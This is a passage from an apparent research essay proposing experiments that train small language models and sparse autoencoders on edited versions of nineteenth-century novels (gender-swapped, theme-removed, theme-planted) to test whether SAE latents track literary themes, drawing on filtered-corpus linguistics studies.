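The two positions are also closer than they seem, because Peng, Movva and colleagues do not use "unknown" to mean that nobody has thought of the concept. They mean that the researcher could not have named in advance the one that answers the question. Surprise is a familiar idea, and the discovery was that it predicted clicks. A theme that critics know well is therefore unknown, in this sense, to an analyst who hasn't seen their list. A literary test could be set up as a discovery task:

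1. Critics list the themes of the novels, mark passages for each one, and seal the list.
2. An analyst who has not read the novels looks through the latents and proposes themes, with a description that others can apply to new passages.
3. A third person, who does not know which themes come from the critics and which are decoys, matches the analyst's proposals with the combined list.
4. The critics open the list, count the themes that the analyst missed, and read the passages for any proposals that matched nothing.

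The last step allows for real discoveries. If the critics reread the novels and agree that a proposed theme is there, the SAE has found something they overlooked, and the theme should not count as a mistake.

The result would still come from a small model trained on old novels. The themes that critics list first are also likely to be common and obvious, and rarer concepts should be harder to find. If the analyst found 12 of 20 sealed themes, the 40 per cent miss rate would probably understate how much the same kind of SAE overlooks elsewhere.

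## Training on altered corpora

The tests so far leave the novels unchanged, but a closed corpus is small enough to edit. A researcher can train a new language model and a new SAE on the edited version to see whether the latents change as predicted. This would test experimentally whether a latent matches a critic's theme. Suppose a latent seems to respond to marrying for money. If a latent that fits this label equally well appears in a model whose training text contains no such marriages, the label is probably wrong. Nobody could run this test on a large commercial model, because they could not find every relevant passage in its training data or afford to retrain it repeatedly. By contrast, Mahran and Simbeck's model took no more than two hours to train.

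### Small models trained on edited text

Linguists already train models on altered corpora. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" does not normally go with a plural. They trained small models on a collection of about 100 million words, then on a version without the 2,448 examples they had detected. To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase above four scrambled or incomplete versions, which would happen by chance 6.25 per cent of the time. The models passed about 70 per cent of items after training on the full text and 47 per cent after training on the edited text.

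The models had therefore learned much of what they needed from other sentences. When Misra and Mahowald also removed related expressions, such as "a few plums" and "6 months is a long time", the models scored the phrase lower. Removing a large random set of sentences had less effect. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, and each result is an average over three random seeds. Misra and Mahowald also replaced 300 of the phrases with a scrambled form to test whether examples missed by their search could explain the result. This made almost no difference, so a few hundred missed examples probably wouldn't have mattered.

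Patil, Jumelet and colleagues applied the method to 15 grammatical patterns in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize* (2024). They trained 160 models, covering two architectures with five seeds each on the full text and on each of 15 filtered versions. For most patterns, removing the direct examples barely changed accuracy.

Reversing examples in a training corpus can have more effect than removing them. English speakers can say "gave the dog a bone" or "gave a bone to the dog", and they tend to put the shorter phrase first. *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) found that small models still acquired this preference from a text without such sentences. The preference disappeared when the researchers rewrote each sentence in its other form, so that the longer phrase usually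 came first.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for the training sentences from which a language model learns a grammatical pattern without direct examples of it. For each of 15 patterns, they set the direct examples aside and estimated which other sentences most affected the model's grammatical preferences. They then retrained the model without the top 60,000, about 2.5 per cent of the text. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. For the five patterns with at least 60,000 direct examples, removing 60,000 of those reduced accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence. Similarly, a critic who marks the most obvious scenes about marriage and money might miss the passages from which a model learned to connect the two.

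The closest experiment on subject matter used SimpleStories, the synthetic stories labelled by topic. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 2.5 billion parameters on sets of about 200,000 stories, each set spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models fine-tuned in the ordinary way on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. The models had already trained on 50 billion tokens of web pages, books and other text, so the stories were not a closed corpus. The experiment measured only what the models wrote, so it does not show whether any latents changed.

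### SAEs after a change of training text

No published study seems to have trained SAEs on models trained on an altered literary corpus. The nearest work is *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026). It trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2-2B for five further rounds, each on text generated by the previous round's model. A matched copy of each model was trained on the same amount of real text.

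An SAE trained before the first round became steadily worse at reconstructing the activations of models trained on their own output, compared with the matched copies. Training the SAE further on the new activations largely fixed this. On Pythia, probes using all the latents recovered, but probes limited to one, two or five latents stayed worse than in the control. The information was still there but had spread over more latents. Results on Gemma varied between layers.

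A researcher can't reuse one sparse autoencoder (SAE) across models trained on different versions of the novels. If the best latent for a theme detects it less accurately after an edit to the novels, the theme may only have spread across several latents, so the researcher should also test a probe on all the SAE's latents.

### Four versions of the 37 novels

An experiment on nineteenth-century fiction could use four versions of Mahran and Simbeck's corpus, starting with the original text. The corpus's 37 novels can be cut into nearly 30,000 passages of 256 tokens, the most their model can process at once.

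#### Genders exchanged

The second version swaps the genders of all the characters. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) did this to single passages with a dictionary of paired words, turning "mother" into "father" and "she" into "he". Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, did it to whole novels with a list of more than 930 replacements, which changed 14,257 of the 122,264 words in *Pride and Prejudice* (11.7 per cent). Rules make nearly all the changes, and a language model only makes choices such as whether "her" becomes "him" or "his".

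Relying on a language model alone to alter the corpus would be risky, because its mistakes could reflect the associations the experiment is meant to study. When Draelos tried ChatGPT on *The Great Gatsby*, it changed the sex of a dog but not that of a woman who cooked breakfast.

If every replacement were one-to-one, the swapped text would be the original with some words renamed, and a model trained on it from scratch would learn the same patterns under the new names. Underwood and colleagues found that nineteenth-century novelists mentioned "spirits" more often when describing women. If a model trained on the original text has a latent that responds to both "she" and "spirits", a model trained on the swapped text should have one that responds to both "he" and "spirits".

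A perfect swap therefore adds little to what a researcher could learn by giving gender-swapped prompts to the original model. It is more useful as a control with a known answer. Mahran and Simbeck found that female was the hub of their concept network. If that result comes from the novels, the hub should become male after the swap. If the hub stays female, the prompts or the labels are the more likely cause.

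Real gender swaps are less exact. Titles distinguish married from unmarried women but not men, and Draelos has to turn "chambermaid" into "manservant". Draelos also renamed Elizabeth Bennet "Theodore" after finding the story hard to follow with a male Elizabeth. A model trained from scratch would have less trouble with the name, because it has no reason to expect Elizabeth to be a woman.

#### Marriage separated from money

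For the third version, readers mark every passage in which money is a motive for marrying. If the theme covers 5 per cent of the corpus, that is about 1,500 passages. The researcher replaces each with a passage of equal length from another novel of the period. The new passages should use words such as "fortune" and "married" as often as the old ones, but nobody in them should marry for money. For example, one character might lose a fortune at cards while another marries for love. A latent that responds only to one of these words should then stay much the same.

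Any cut damages the plots, so this version needs a control. In a second copy of the corpus, the same new passages replace 1,500 others that use the same words without the motive, as far as the novels contain such passages. The two copies then differ mainly in whether the theme remains.

#### A planted theme

The fourth version adds a connection that the novels lack, for example between growing plants and honesty. A writer produces 400 short scenes in which a character plants a tree or a bed of beans and then admits to a lie, and another 400 that pair ordinary events, such as a game of cards followed by a walk. A control version swaps the second halves of the two sets, so that confessions follow card games and walks follow planting. The added scenes contain the same sentences in both versions and make up about 2.7 per cent of the corpus, but only the fourth version connects planting with honesty.

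To look for a latent that has captured the connection, the researcher records each latent's average activation on four kinds of new scene and calculates:

I = a(both) − a(planting only) − a(confession only) + a(neither)

A latent for words of confession might have activations of 4, 0, 4 and 0, which gives an I of 0. A latent for the planted theme might have 5, 1, 1 and 0, which gives an I of 3. I can also be positive when weak evidence from both halves adds up to more than the latent's threshold. That should happen about as often in the control version, so the theme counts as found only if I is higher in the planted version than in the control.

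This theme is much thinner than any in Austen, but the researcher knows exactly where it is in the text. The model may still fail to learn it.

#### The predictions

| Version | If latents track learned themes | If latents track single words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One is active when a character marries for money, even without the usual words, and inactive when the words appear without the motive | Some are active on "fortune" or "married" wherever they occur |
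| Genders exchanged | One that joined "she" with "the visitor's spirits" has a counterpart that joins "he" with the same phrase | Those for "she" and "he" are inactive on "the visitor's spirits" in both models |
| Marriage separated from money | The best latent for the theme gets worse by more than in the control | Those for "fortune" and "married" are as good as in the control |
| Planted theme | Some have a higher I than any in the control | Those for planting and for confessing appear in both versions, with similar values of I |

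### Seeds, controls and the loss to reach first

With the two controls, there are six versions of the text. Each version needs five language models trained with different random seeds. The models should be matched across versions, as in the experiments by Dai and colleagues, so that those with the same seed start from the same random weights and receive their passages in the same order.

Five pairs is the smallest number that can give a significant result on its own at the usual 5 per cent threshold. If an edit had no effect, the probability that all five pairs would differ in the predicted direction is 1/32, or about 3 per cent. With four pairs, the probability is 1/16, or about 6 per cent.

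With three SAEs trained on one layer of each model, the study would need 30 language models and 90 SAEs. If each took two hours to train, all 120 would take ten days on one machine. The researcher would also need the separate test passages, blinding and decoys already described.

Before training any SAEs, the researcher should check that the language models are good enough:

1. Every model reaches a loss of 4.1 or lower on the same held-out novels. This is equivalent to a perplexity of about 60, the level of Mahran and Simbeck's model. Models of the gender-swapped text get a swapped copy of the held-out novels.
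2. Matched models differ in loss by no more than models of the same text with different seeds.
3. The original model has learned the theme. Given 200 pairs of short scenes that differ only in the suitor's income, it makes the heroine's acceptance more probable for the richer man in at least 60 per cent of pairs. Guessing would achieve this less than 1 per cent of the time.
4. The model of the planted text makes a confession more probable after planting than after a card game, in new scenes.

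The third condition is the hardest to meet, but without it the result could be misleading. If the original model never learned to connect marriage with money, removing the connection would change nothing, and the result would look the same as the one predicted for single-word latents.

### Traces and side effects

Removing a theme from a novel is harder than removing a grammatical pattern, because no program can find every instance. Yao and colleagues checked 4,000 of the sentences that their search had passed over and found one it should have caught, which implied about 2,250 in the whole text. They added the same number of sentences with the opposite word order to offset them. If readers checked 1,000 of the 28,000 or so passages left in the novels and found no marriages for money, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence would still be about 85 such passages. The corpus is small enough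 that readers could check every passage instead.

Indirect traces would remain even then. Without her explanation, Charlotte Lucas would still live in a comfortable parsonage with a husband few people could love, and neighbours would still discuss the income of every bachelor who arrives. A model could learn a good deal from these details, so the latent may weaken without disappearing. A bolder edit would follow the example of the reversed sentences and rewrite the proposals so that wealth counts against a suitor.

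Edits also change things the researcher meant to leave alone. One filter used by Patil and colleagues removed 18.5 per cent of sentences, many of them long. They cut all their corpora to the same number of lines, but this one still had 4.2 per cent fewer tokens than the full text. Across their corpora, perplexity had an almost perfect negative correlation with the number of tokens (r = −0.976 for transformers), so replacement passages should match the originals in tokens rather than sentences. Marriage proposals are mostly dialogue between a man and a woman, so replacing them with description could also weaken latents that have nothing to do with money.

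Swapping characters' genders can also leave details that no longer fit. In *The Great Gatsby*, a man has shaving lather on his cheekbone. The swap makes him a woman, so Draelos moved the lather to her ankle by hand, which suggests shaved legs but is an anachronism. A complete read of the novel found about 38 of 3,407 sentences that needed manual changes. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the count was only about 15 of 7,104, but this was based on long excerpts, so some errors probably remain.

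### More text and fewer readers

Corpus size limits all these experiments. Austen's works alone contain only about 3,650 passages of 256 tokens, and 5 per cent of that is about 180 passages. The linguists used corpora of 80 to 100 million tokens, and their largest edits removed more than 500,000 sentences.

Much larger closed corpora now exist. Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a given year. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained on English text from before 1931, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes another, TypewriterLM. *Wieszcz-XIX*, which introduced the pre-1918 Polish models, also lists Ranke-4B, a family of models with cut-off years from 1913 to 1946. The last column below assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute for eight hours every day, and the same ratio of words to tokens as in Austen.

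| Model | Parameters | Training text | Time for one person to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-author model | 124 million | 7.6 million tokens | 50 days |
| Smallest Wieszcz-XIX model | 107 million | 3.1 billion words | 70 years |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 970 years |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1,400 years |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 4,700 years |

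The larger models predict text from their own period better. *A Language Model from 1913* compares them by how many bits they need to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. On text from before each model's cut-off, a model with 340 million parameters called Mr. Chatterbox needs 1.67 bits, TypewriterLM 1.24 and talkie 1.14. The cut-offs and test texts differ, but the gaps are large. These models are far more likely than Mahran and Simbeck's to have learned why Charlotte accepts Mr Collins.

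But nobody can label every marriage for money in 54 billion tokens. A researcher could confirm that a word coined after the texts were written, such as "penicillin", is absent by searching for it, but could not rule out a theme this way. Retraining also takes much more computation. The computation for one pass through the text grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a pass for TypewriterLM takes about 400,000 times as much as a pass through the 37 novels with the ten-author model. More text wouldn't necessarily make the SAE's dictionary reproducible either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge as the data grow, but they assume that there is a single best dictionary and that training finds it.

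The talkie team also offers a comparison model. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, it is a modern model with the same architecture as the vintage one, and it used the same amount of computation. The two models' training texts differ in so many ways that nobody could trace a difference in their latents to one theme.

A planted theme would suit these large models better than a removed one. A researcher could continue training one copy of TypewriterLM on the planted scenes and another on the control scenes, instead of training from scratch. This wouldn't work for marriage and money, because that theme presumably appears many times in the model's existing training data.

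For removal, a corpus of about 100 million tokens may be the best compromise. Small models learned phrases like "a beautiful five days" from roughly that much text, which is 13 times as much as the 37 novels contain. At the same reading speed, ten people could read it all in 66 days.
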